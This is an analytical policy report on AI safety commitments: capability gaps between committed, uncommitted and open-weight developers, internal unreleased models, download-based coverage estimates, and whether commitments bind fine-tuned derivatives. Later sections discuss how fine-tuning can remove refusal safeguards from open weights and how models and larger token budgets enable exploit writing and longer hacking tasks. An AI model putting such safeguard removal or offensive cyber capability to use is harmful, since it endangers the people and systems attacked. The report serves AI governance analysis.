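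The five-month lag also measures only how long uncommitted developers took to match Gemini 3 Pro. They could take more or less time to match GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, almost 8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6.

### Open-weight does not mean uncommitted

Most published estimates of the capability gap compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than developers that signed safety commitments with those that didn't. These groupings don't match. Zhipu (Z.ai) signed the commitments at Seoul and publishes the weights of its GLM models. Moonshot signed no commitments and did not release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro at its launch.

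Epoch AI's latest analysis, from May 2026, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. In October 2025, it had put the gap at three months and 7 points. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier in December 2025.

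Cyber capability has had more attention because the damage is easier to imagine. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. That estimate uses a cyber version of the ECI. Epoch AI first built this version from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the ability to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw).

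| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

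The table doesn't establish a trend, because the two sources' measurements moved in different directions. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models, so by its own tests the gap has narrowed, while Epoch's general gap widened slightly. The cyber gap can also lengthen suddenly with a single release. For example, Epoch found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in cyber ability.

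Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, so the GLM figures don't measure how far an uncommitted developer lags behind the leader. That lag can be much smaller than the gap between open-weight and proprietary models, as Moonshot's October model, Kimi, shows. At the time, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best proprietary one on the Artificial Analysis index. According to a comparison that Pearl quotes, the gap would have been 3 points if Moonshot had released Kimi's weights, which puts Moonshot, an uncommitted developer, 3 points from the top on that version of the index. Kimi also came first on one of Artificial Analysis's tests of computer use.

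The uncommitted gap measures how soon a company without commitments could develop a dangerous ability. The open-weight gap measures how soon anyone can have that ability without a developer watching, even if the developer signed commitments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August to strengthen its safeguards. Z.ai had signed commitments, but it could not recall copies of the weights after releasing them.

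### What the leaders have not released

Public rankings include only models that outsiders can test. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic gave the first detailed view of what those rankings miss. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, including one for an unreleased model. Kaplan followed on 4 December with Anthropic's. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's charts also gave results for three internal models:

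| Anthropic model | Pretraining loss | Internal capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, released June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1, released August | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Opus 5.5, released September | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2, best released model | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

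The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). This version relies mostly on private tests, and its scores are not on the same scale as the public ECI. Fable 5.1, for instance, scores 174.6 here but 164 on the public ECI, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Subtracting Kimi's 151.6 from 186.3 would therefore not give a meaningful gap.

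Within Anthropic's scale, though, we can express the lead of its best internal model in months. The internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, or 3.5 a month. The November model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2, which is about two months of progress at that rate.

OpenAI's loss figures lead to a similar estimate. Its internal model has a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February. At that rate, the difference of 0.029 also amounts to a little over two months of progress.

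If an uncommitted developer matches a released model after five months, and the leader's internal models are two months ahead of its released ones, the real lag is about seven months. That assumes the follower releases its own models immediately, but Moonshot, Alibaba and Xiaomi may also have better models in-house, and the real lag could then be shorter than the public one. Adding the known internal models to a top-N count would raise coverage on the Seoul list, but only because two signatories chose to disclose theirs.

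Unreleased models also make coverage a weaker indicator of safety, because a company can use its strongest model for months to speed up its own research before any outsider tests it. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to let embedded evaluators test such models. These evaluators are outside auditors with access similar to an employee's.

### Why pretraining loss is not a capability score

Loss is tempting as a replacement for benchmarks because it gives one number that doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly, and a developer can measure it before the riskier later stages of training. To calculate it, a developer runs the model over text that was not in its training data and looks at the probability p the model gave to each token that actually came next:

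loss = average of −log p over all tokens

Perplexity, the term Pachocki uses, is the exponential of a model's loss. Lower is better for both. He proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, Kaplan objects to using it alone as a limit. His figures, as given in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and by 凤凰网, show how large the omission can be:

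| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher after training in step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4.5, a larger pretrained model without that training, has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a clearly lower capability score. Epoch AI's public index also places GPT-4.5 (137) below o3 (147). A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

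The relation between loss and the ECI also changes over time. Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. According to 凤凰网, they found no matching acceleration in the ECI. The mismatch also makes the two-month estimate of OpenAI's internal lead rougher than the estimate of Anthropic's, which is based on capability scores.

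Loss can't yet be used to rank developers. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, so its figure of 0.761 and Anthropic's 0.237 are not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that differences in how companies divide text into tokens also affect the result. He still thinks loss is useful for following one company's models over time, and called on Google to publish its figures. Anyone can calculate an open-weight model's loss on a text of their choice, so the main obstacle to a common measure is the closed models of companies that have signed the commitments.

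### Benchmark tuning, distillation and inference budgets

A following developer can look closer to the leader than it is by training on problems that resemble the tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had almost closed, and in the same chapter reported growing doubts about whether benchmarks are reliable. Such training could explain Kimi's fall when Artificial Analysis changed its tests, but the new tests may also have given more weight to things Kimi does less well.

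If tuning had added even 2 points to Kimi K2.6's ECI score, the true lag would be more than eight months instead of five.

However, practical results make the followers hard to dismiss. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* asks whether the model's results are real, given its small size, and says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work. Even the strongest individual results need careful interpretation. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GLM-5.3 at 62% on a test of business workflows, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 60%, but this does not make it the better model overall.

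A following developer's lag may also be a poor guide to what it could do alone if it relies on distillation, which means training its model on another model's answers. Such a developer may be able to copy the leaders quickly without being able to overtake them. If the leaders stopped releasing better models, it would have nothing new to copy and might stall. An uncommitted developer that relies on distillation might therefore progress less during a pause by everyone else, but its existing models would be no less dangerous, because a copied ability to write exploits works as well as an original one.

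The budget for running a model may matter more than either. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete, in terms of how long the tasks take a person. With two million tokens per attempt, GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours. With ten million, it managed 10.5 hours. The study found that this length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the gain from the larger budget equals:

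log₂(10.5 ÷ 3.1) × 5.7 months ≈ 10 months of progress

The study also estimated that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. If an open model gained as much from extra tokens as GPT-5.3 Codex did, an attacker willing to spend five times as much could more than make up that gap. The leaders could buy more tokens too and stay ahead, but an attacker only needs to reach the level at which an attack works. For an important enough target, paying five times as much may be a small obstacle.

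## Download counts for open-weight models

Download counts are the best public evidence of how widely open-weight models have spread, and most of them come from Hugging Face. By March 2026, Seoul signatories accounted for about 43% of downloads of the leading open language models, and signatories with a published safety framework accounted for about 34%. Adding the Chinese alliance's list raises coverage to at least 93%. The Seoul share has probably fallen since March, because downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models have grown much faster than those of other models. None of these figures includes closed models such as Anthropic's Claude.

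### What Hugging Face counts

A model on Hugging Face is a folder of files, and a large model's parameters may fill dozens of them. To avoid counting one model many times, the site counts requests for one representative file, according to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*. This is usually a small settings file called config.json. The count includes HEAD requests, which retrieve a file's details but not the file itself. A program that checks every morning whether a model has changed can therefore add a download a day without copying any parameters.

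The rule is different for GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. Every GGUF file counts, so a person who copies a folder with eight versions of a model adds eight downloads. The count can also be too low. Users in *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, a thread on the company's forum, explain that a program that fetches a model's parameters without its settings file may add nothing. Another thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, reports all-time totals that fell from one day to the next. Nobody outside the company knows why, so it is safest to treat such a fall as a correction.

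Automated requests inflate download counts the most. Hugging Face's ordinary figures include repeat downloads by the same user. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests repeatedly download Meta's tiny OPT-125M, a model hardly anyone uses.

The most extreme case is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that is several years old and cannot hold a conversation. It turns sentences into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare them. It had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026, or more than seven million a day, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*.

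### What the counts miss

Hugging Face's download counts miss most use of models outside the site. Lambert and Brand point out that cloud companies keep their own copies of models, so their customers' use may not add to the count. People in China can also download models from Alibaba's site ModelScope, and Hugging Face's counts exclude those downloads.

The missing ModelScope downloads probably make coverage on the Seoul list look too high, since the site's users are likely to favour Chinese models. The size of this gap is hard to estimate. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* reports that Alibaba announced in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads, while Hugging Face had counted 2.045 billion for the year so far. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to ModelScope and other platforms. But it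 describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total, whereas Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) describes it as the total for the past six months. Subtracting one figure from the other could therefore mix two different periods.

Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls downloads "a very noisy metric" but the best one available. The noise affects the share of downloads covered by commitments less than it affects total downloads, because much of it applies to committed and uncommitted developers alike. It does distort that share when one group makes more of the small models often used in automated tests, and Alibaba makes many of these.

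### Why estimates of China's share range from 17% to 56%

Nobody publishes download counts by whether a model's developer has made a safety commitment, so estimates of coverage have to start from counts by country or developer. Published estimates of China's share differ mostly because they leave out different things.

Longpre and colleagues had the most precise data. They used Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025, which count at most one download of each model per user per day. They dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. Their main results count only downloads made when the model was less than a year old. This removes most of the automatic traffic to old models, but it also removes downloads by people who still use them.

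By one estimate, China had 17.1% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and the United States had 15.8%. Both shares are low because 33.8% of downloads went to models uploaded by people with no known affiliation and 23.8% to those from international or online groups. One such group, lmstudio-community, repackages other developers' models for personal computers. It had 16.4% of all the downloads, more than the official DeepSeek and Qwen accounts combined. When it repackages a Qwen model, the downloads count toward the group's share rather than China's.

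The project's public dashboard gives much higher figures. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports 44.2% for China and 27.9% for the United States among popular new models, and AI World puts the Chinese share of 2025 downloads above 45%. The dashboard uses Hugging Face's public counts, which include repeat downloads. If China's 2.7 billion downloads are 44.2% of the total, the total is about 6.1 billion, nearly three times what the researchers counted over five years without repeats. Unaffiliated users and online groups account for only 21% of the dashboard's total.

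In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put China's share of downloads over the past year at 41% but did not explain its method. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%. The spring report also attributes 39% of 2025 downloads to independent developers. The three shares add up to more than 100%, so the country figures probably treat independent developers differently. If we exclude downloads not assigned to a country from the shares in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, China has 40% and the United States 37%, almost the same as Hugging Face's figures. The periods differ by six months, so the match could be a coincidence.

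Lambert and Brand's ATOM Report tracks only about 1,500 language models from well-known developers. It excludes search models such as all-MiniLM and has no category for unaffiliated users. For November 2023 to March 2026, it counts 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, 723 million of American models and 163 million of European models.

| Estimate | Models counted | China | United States | China's share of the two |
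|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds, under a year old, no repeats | 17.1% | 15.8% | 52% |
| Their public dashboard | Popular new models, with repeats | 44.2% | 27.9% | 61% |
| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | No method given | 41% | 36.5% | 53% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | 56% | 36% | 61% |

The last column compares only China and the United States, which removes the disagreement about unaffiliated users. China's share then ranges from 52% to 61%, a much smaller spread than 17% to 56%.

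Lambert and Brand's data are best suited to measuring coverage, because they identify developers that we can check against the commitment lists and focus on language models, which the commitments mostly concern. Coverage would be very different if downloads were credited to whoever uploaded the file. In the main table from Longpre and colleagues, American and French uploaders together have 16.8% of downloads, so coverage on the Seoul list could hardly exceed 17% before adding Zhipu and MiniMax. Most of the downloads that drop out of coverage are credited to people and groups that have signed no commitments, many of whom were redistributing models from companies that had. Whether a company's commitments apply to those copies is a separate question.

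### Lambert and Brand's two totals

Downloads for the three regions add up to 2.04 billion, but Lambert and Brand also write that their 1,500 models had over 3 billion downloads in the same period. They don't reconcile the totals, though their description of the data suggests three reasons for the difference.

- Up to July 2025, they removed unusual spikes from the daily counts. A spike was a day far outside the range of the middle half of days.
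- Their history before July 2025 covers only six developers: Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. Earlier downloads of other developers' models may be in the larger total and missing from the smaller one.
- The regional totals cover only the United States, China and Europe, so a model from Canada or the United Arab Emirates would have no region.

The first reason is probably the most important, since Lambert and Brand describe the early data as full of large, unexplained variations. If the missing billion downloads are split among developers much as the rest are, coverage doesn't change. The Seoul list's coverage would fall from 43% to 30% if none of the missing downloads were of signatories' models, and rise to 62% if all of them were.

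### Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek

European models led the early downloads, thanks to Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, both from France's Mistral AI. American models took the lead after Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Llama came in several sizes, and its licence allowed most companies to use it. This change had little effect on the share of downloads from companies that signed the Seoul commitments, because Mistral AI and Meta had both signed.

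The next change did affect coverage. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and developers soon began to build on it instead of Llama. DeepSeek followed with its V3 and R1 models around the turn of the year. R1 drew worldwide attention, and other Chinese companies began to publish far more models. Baidu, for example, went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to over 100 in 2025, according to the site. In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3 and Meta released Llama 4, which did not revive Llama's growth.

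By Lambert and Brand's count, Chinese models passed American ones in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. Qwen passed Llama in September, with 325.4 million downloads against 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million. Over those six months, Qwen gained about 617 million downloads and Llama about 152 million.

Alibaba's main advantage is that it makes models of nearly every size. Six small models from its Qwen3 family had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, slightly more than the 32.8 million for all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined. DeepSeek publishes a few very large models and has 47% of the downloads of models above 250 billion parameters, the largest size class. But its cumulative downloads passed Mistral's only in January 2026, with 128.2 million against 124.3 million.

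Permissive licences have helped too. The August 2026 Hugging Face report examined 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion parameters. According to CCPIT, 81% used the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, and none was limited to non-commercial use. Anyone may therefore build a product on these models, and Alibaba's promises to test and monitor its own releases give it no control over what others do with them.

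### Coverage on each list

A first estimate for the Seoul list counts every American and European download as committed and every Chinese one as uncommitted:

(723 + 163) ÷ 2,036 = 43.5%

This count includes some developers that have not signed and leaves out some that have. The Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit with 14.8 million downloads, has not signed, and neither has Hugging Face, whose small SmolLM models are part of the European total. Zhipu and MiniMax signed at Seoul but are part of the Chinese total.

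Lambert and Brand's figures for individual developers narrow the range. Some are for slightly different dates, and each of the three marked as remainders is a regional total minus the known developers' figures.

| Developer | Cumulative downloads (millions) | Seoul | Chinese alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 942 | No | Yes |
| Meta (Llama) | 476 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | At least 128 | No | Yes |
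| Mistral AI | At least 124 | Yes | No |
| Google and Microsoft (remainder) | About 112 | Yes | No |
| Other Chinese developers (remainder) | At most 80 | Zhipu and MiniMax only | Some |
| OpenAI | 79 | Yes | No |
| Hugging Face (remainder) | At most 39 | No | No |
| Nvidia | 31 | Yes | No |
| Allen Institute and other small American developers | About 17 | No | No |
| IBM | 9 | Yes | No |

Confirmed Seoul signatories account for 831 million downloads, or 41%. Adding the remaining European downloads and those of all other Chinese developers would raise the share to 47%, but that is too high because the Chinese remainder also includes Moonshot, Tencent, Baidu and several others. The remainder also has to exclude any downloads DeepSeek gained after January. The most reasonable estimate is about 43%.

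The same table gives coverage for the other lists.

| Commitment list | Nominal coverage by downloads |
|---|---|
| Seoul | 41–47% |
| Seoul, with a published safety framework | 34% |
| White House accord | 29–34% |
| EU Code of Practice | 16–18% |
| Paris Call | 12–17% |
| Chinese alliance | 53–56% |
| Seoul and Chinese alliance together | 93–99% |

The 34% for published frameworks covers Meta, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. Meta accounts for more than two-thirds of it, so the figure depends heavily on one company's framework and on models that are mostly one or two years old. Coverage under the EU Code is so low because Meta refused to sign it.

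Developers on at least one of the two lists account for at least 93% of downloads, so very few downloads come from developers that have made no promise. Moonshot and Xiaomi, the best-known developers on neither list, are part of a remainder that makes up at most 4% of downloads. Alibaba accounts for almost half of the combined coverage, but its commitments do not include the Seoul promise to halt dangerous development.

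### Coverage since March 2026

Cumulative totals change slowly, so they understate recent shifts in developers' shares of downloads. Between March 2025 and March 2026, the models that Lambert and Brand follow gained about 1.7 billion downloads. American and European developers had 38% of these, compared with 43.5% of the cumulative total. In February 2026 alone, Qwen had 68% of the downloads of the nine leading developers. Coverage within this group was below 32% that month, because Qwen's developer, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not signed at Seoul.

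Hugging Face's August report shows Qwen even further ahead. According to CCPIT, the report lists 2,045 million downloads since January for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. theCUBE Research puts Qwen's total at about 55 times Moonshot's, which implies about 37 million for Moonshot. Together, Google and Meta had 24% of the four developers' downloads. This figure is only a partial measure of coverage because it leaves out OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia among the signatories and DeepSeek among the non-signatories.

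The August figures also cover more kinds of model than Lambert and Brand's do. Google had 418 million downloads in about seven months, while in the earlier data Google and Microsoft together had about 112 million since 2023. Older Google models for search and classification probably explain most of the difference. Combining the figures into one series would therefore show a jump in Google's popularity that may not have happened.

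The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an article that a language model wrote from a public record of Hugging Face's counters, gives Qwen 51% of language-model downloads for September, up from 29% a year earlier, and Meta 4.6%. Meta's downloads fell by 19% over the year while the total grew 2.8-fold. These figures need checking against the underlying data before anyone relies on them, but they fit the trend in the August report. If they are right, the Seoul signatories have at most 49% of downloads, and much less if DeepSeek and other developers outside the list have a large part of the rest.

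This count credits each download to the developer of the original model, even when somebody else uploaded the copy. Copies uploaded by others received 38% of the downloads credited to Qwen, 70% of Mistral's and 8% of OpenAI's. Counting only downloads from official accounts therefore greatly understates Mistral's popularity, which lowers the estimated coverage on the Seoul list.

Qwen's lead may not last. TNW reports that the Chinese government has been considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models, and that Meta and Nvidia have released new open models. If foreign users could no longer get new Qwen models, the Seoul list's share of new downloads would rise, though copies people already have would keep working.

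Likes on Hugging Face, which work like bookmarks, are a poor substitute for download data. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news article on the autumn edition of Hugging Face's report, says that Chinese models hold most places among the most popular open models. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, gained more than 13,000 likes in its first month. But The AI Wire's August *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) found that only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded. None of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026, and thirteen dated from 2022.

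### Small models dominate the counts

Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Downloads are even more skewed toward small models across all of Hugging Face, where, according to theCUBE Research, models with fewer than one billion parameters have 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion have 1%. These two percentages cover only models whose developers state a size.

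Hugging Face found that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A small number of very large models raised the mean, so it is a poor guide to the size of a typical download.

Small models are cheap to run and convenient for testing, but they are much less likely than large ones to give somebody a dangerous ability. The Seoul commitments are limited to frontier models, so they would rarely apply to a model of one billion parameters. Calculating coverage separately for each size is therefore more useful. Lambert and Brand list the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes as of 23 May 2026. Crediting each model to the company that released it gives the following coverage.

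| Parameters | Downloads of the top ten (millions) | Seoul list | With a published framework | Seoul and Chinese lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 299 | 29% | 29% | 91% |
| 1–5 billion | 844 | 19% | 19% | 100% |
| 7–9 billion | 650 | 55% | 41% | 100% |
| 10–50 billion | 276 | 51% | 43% | 100% |
| 50–100 billion | 87 | 55% | 55% | 93% |
| 100–250 billion | 78 | 75% | 48% | 95% |
| Over 250 billion | 119 | 27% | 21% | 90% |
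| All seventy models | 2,353 | 38% | 32% | 98% |

Coverage on the Seoul list is lowest for models of one to five billion parameters, where Qwen is strongest. These models also have the most downloads, so they lower overall coverage. One of them, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, has 206.8 million downloads, almost 9% of the total for all seventy models. Leaving it out would raise overall coverage from 38% to 41%.

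Among models of 100 to 250 billion parameters, coverage on the Seoul list is 75%, largely because of OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. It falls to 27% for the largest models, where DeepSeek has five of the top ten. The largest class matters most for severe risks. Of its 119 million downloads, 71 million are of DeepSeek models and another 12 million are of Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot, which is on neither list. But size is only a rough guide to ability, and some of these models are old. For example, many smaller models have overtaken Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024.

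### Comparing models of the same size

A raw ranking would always favour small models, and it would favour older models too, because they have had longer to collect downloads. Lambert and Brand therefore compare each model with others of similar size at the same age. Their Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) is:

RAM = (model's downloads t days after release) ÷ (downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class t days after release)

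A score of 1 means that a model has as many downloads as the tenth most downloaded model of its size had at the same age. The score is calculated at seven ages, from 7 to 365 days. The comparison uses the tenth-ranked model because a single very popular model can raise the average for a size class about tenfold but hardly affects the tenth-place figure. If the tenth-place figure is lower at a later age, which can happen because fewer models are old enough to compare, the earlier, higher figure is kept.

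Among models with one to five billion parameters, tenth place required 24,000 downloads after a week and 1.5 million after 60 days. Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000 after a week, about 7 times the tenth-place figure, which gives it a score of about 7. DeepSeek's OCR model, which reads text from images, scored almost 13 at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had a strong launch for its size, though the same number of downloads would have been a huge success for a large model.

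Committed developers do better on this metric than on raw download counts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B scored 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 17 after a week and 11 after 60 days. Both companies are Seoul signatories with published frameworks. Zhipu signed but has no published framework. Its GLM-5 scored 20 after a month, while its earlier GLM 4.7 stayed below 1.

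RAM scores can't replace downloads in a coverage calculation. A score of 20 means four times as many downloads as a score of 5 only if the two models are the same size and age, and adding scores from different size classes gives a meaningless total. Early scores can also be low for models that spread later. DeepSeek V3.2 scored below 1 for as long as Lambert and Brand tracked it after release, but by 23 May it had 16 million downloads, the fourth most among models with more than 250 billion parameters. MiniMax M2.1, by contrast, fell from a score of 4 after a week to 0.8 after 90 days.

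## Whether commitments reach fine-tuned versions of open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change it and publish the result. People have done this more than 100,000 times with Alibaba's Qwen models alone. These modified versions usually come from someone other than the company that signed a commitment, so anyone estimating coverage has to decide whether the commitment still applies to them.

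Neither the Seoul nor the Chinese commitments make a developer responsible for what others build from its models. The Seoul signatories did agree to consider foreseeable misuse before releasing a model, which should include the chance that somebody will remove its safeguards. The Seoul list covers 43% of downloads when only original models are counted. Including derivatives lowers that to roughly 34% to 40%, depending on how they are counted.

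### How people modify a model

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes. Training an adapter takes less computing power, because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains only a small set of extra ones to load alongside them. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and needs no training. Quantization stores each parameter with less precision, so the model takes up less memory and runs on cheaper hardware.

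People use fine-tuning, adapters and merging to change how a model behaves. A quantized copy usually gives nearly the same answers as the original, although very coarse rounding can make it noticeably worse.

Among popular models, quantization is also the most common of these changes. For *Economies of Open Intelligence*, trained annotators labelled 2,875 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Quantized models accounted for 12.2% of this group's downloads in 2025, up from 3.8% in 2024. Models made with adapters and similar methods accounted for 8.8%, and merged models for 1.3%. Some of these versions came from the original developers. The sample also includes image generators, for which hobbyists make many adapters, so the shares for language models alone could be quite different.

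Later training can weaken a model's safeguards because its tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same parameters as everything else it has learned. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the developer's safety filters stay on when a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's own platform, as Google allows with several Gemini models. If the developer instead publishes the weights, users may be able to disable every protection unless the model has safeguards that resist tampering. The institute found no such safeguards in Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen models, DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 or Mistral Large 3.

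Fine-tuning can also add abilities. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, describes institutions that quickly and materially changed what open-weight models could do by fine-tuning them, even with fairly small data sets.

### Duties before release and after it

A developer could have a duty to consider, before publishing a model's weights, how other people might modify the model. It could also have a duty to monitor or answer for what they make. The developer can meet the first duty by testing the model before release. The second is much harder to carry out because the developer doesn't know who has copies.

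The Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, does not mention modification, but it supports the duty before release. Signatories promise to assess risks before deployment, taking into account how well their safeguards work against "foreseeable use and misuse". Someone removing an open-weight model's safeguards is foreseeable, so a signatory that tests only the version with safeguards intact has not assessed the risk created by releasing it.

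The same text gives little support for a duty that continues after a model's release. It refers throughout to the signatories' own models, and its promise to protect weights covers only unreleased ones. Signatories do promise to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", which could include tracking what happens to a published model. But the text's strongest measure is not deploying a model at all, which is no longer possible once the model has been published.

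Signatories to the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The text doesn't define these measures, which could mean testing how easily the safeguards can be removed or only warning users in the documentation. Signatories also promise to test models before each release or update. That promise would apply to a Qwen model that Tencent, a signatory, fine-tuned and published, but not to one fine-tuned by an anonymous hobbyist. Alibaba, which develops Qwen, would not have to check the hobbyist's version under the commitments.

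The EU Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), does mention those who modify models. Its signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with "licensees, downstream modifiers, and downstream providers" on systemic risk, which may include agreements to share information. Like the Paris Call's acknowledgement that people can strip out safeguards, this wording is weaker than a promise to act.

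A company's safety framework can be more specific. If it sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities, an open-weight model should have to stay below that threshold without relying on safeguards that users can remove. Nvidia's framework had no capability thresholds as of December 2025, so it set no level at which a modified Nemotron model would become unacceptable. For Meta, OpenAI and Google, whose frameworks did have thresholds, it matters whether the company must test a version without safeguards before it publishes any weights.

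The frameworks may matter less here than expected, because by June 2026 OpenAI, Google and Meta were keeping the weights of their best models private. The Future of Life Institute classes the models they had published, such as gpt-oss, Gemma and Llama, as non-frontier, so the Seoul commitments may not apply to them. Of the nine companies in the index, only DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published the weights of their best models. Z.ai and Mistral signed at Seoul, but in July the institute was still urging both to publish a safety framework. The companies whose open releases are most likely to fall under the Seoul commitments have therefore not explained publicly how they apply them. In the index, though, "frontier" means a company's own best model, and Mistral Large 3 may be too far behind the leading models to meet the Seoul definition.

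### Licence terms

A licence is the main way for a developer to bind the people who modify its models. Some licences include an acceptable use policy that forbids uses such as fraud or weapons development. A developer could in principle also require anyone who publishes a modified version to test it first or keep the original safeguards.

Most downloads are of models with no such conditions. In the sample of popular models in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, those with an acceptable use policy had 9.7% of downloads in 2025, down from 14.5% in 2023. Models with licences for open use had 55.1%, and models with no documented licence had 31.2%, up from 17.3% in 2022 and earlier. Most large Chinese models have permissive licences, so Alibaba would usually have no grounds to object if somebody removed a Qwen model's safeguards.

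Even a strict licence is hard to enforce. The developer cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers, and usually learns of a breach only if somebody publishes the result or causes harm with it. The developer then has to identify the person, who may be anonymous, and bring a claim in a country where the licence has legal force.

Some developers make users accept conditions or share information before they can download a model. Meta does this with Llama, and such gated models account for a little over 3.6% of downloads. The gate applies only to people who download from the original page. If one of them uploads a modified copy without a gate or a licence, the next user may never learn of the conditions.

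### When EU law treats a modifier as a provider

The EU AI Act gives its duties to a model's "provider", normally the company that developed it and put it on the European market. The Act doesn't specify who is responsible after somebody else modifies the model, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an answer. A modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses compute:

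compute used for the modification > (compute used to train the original model) ÷ 3

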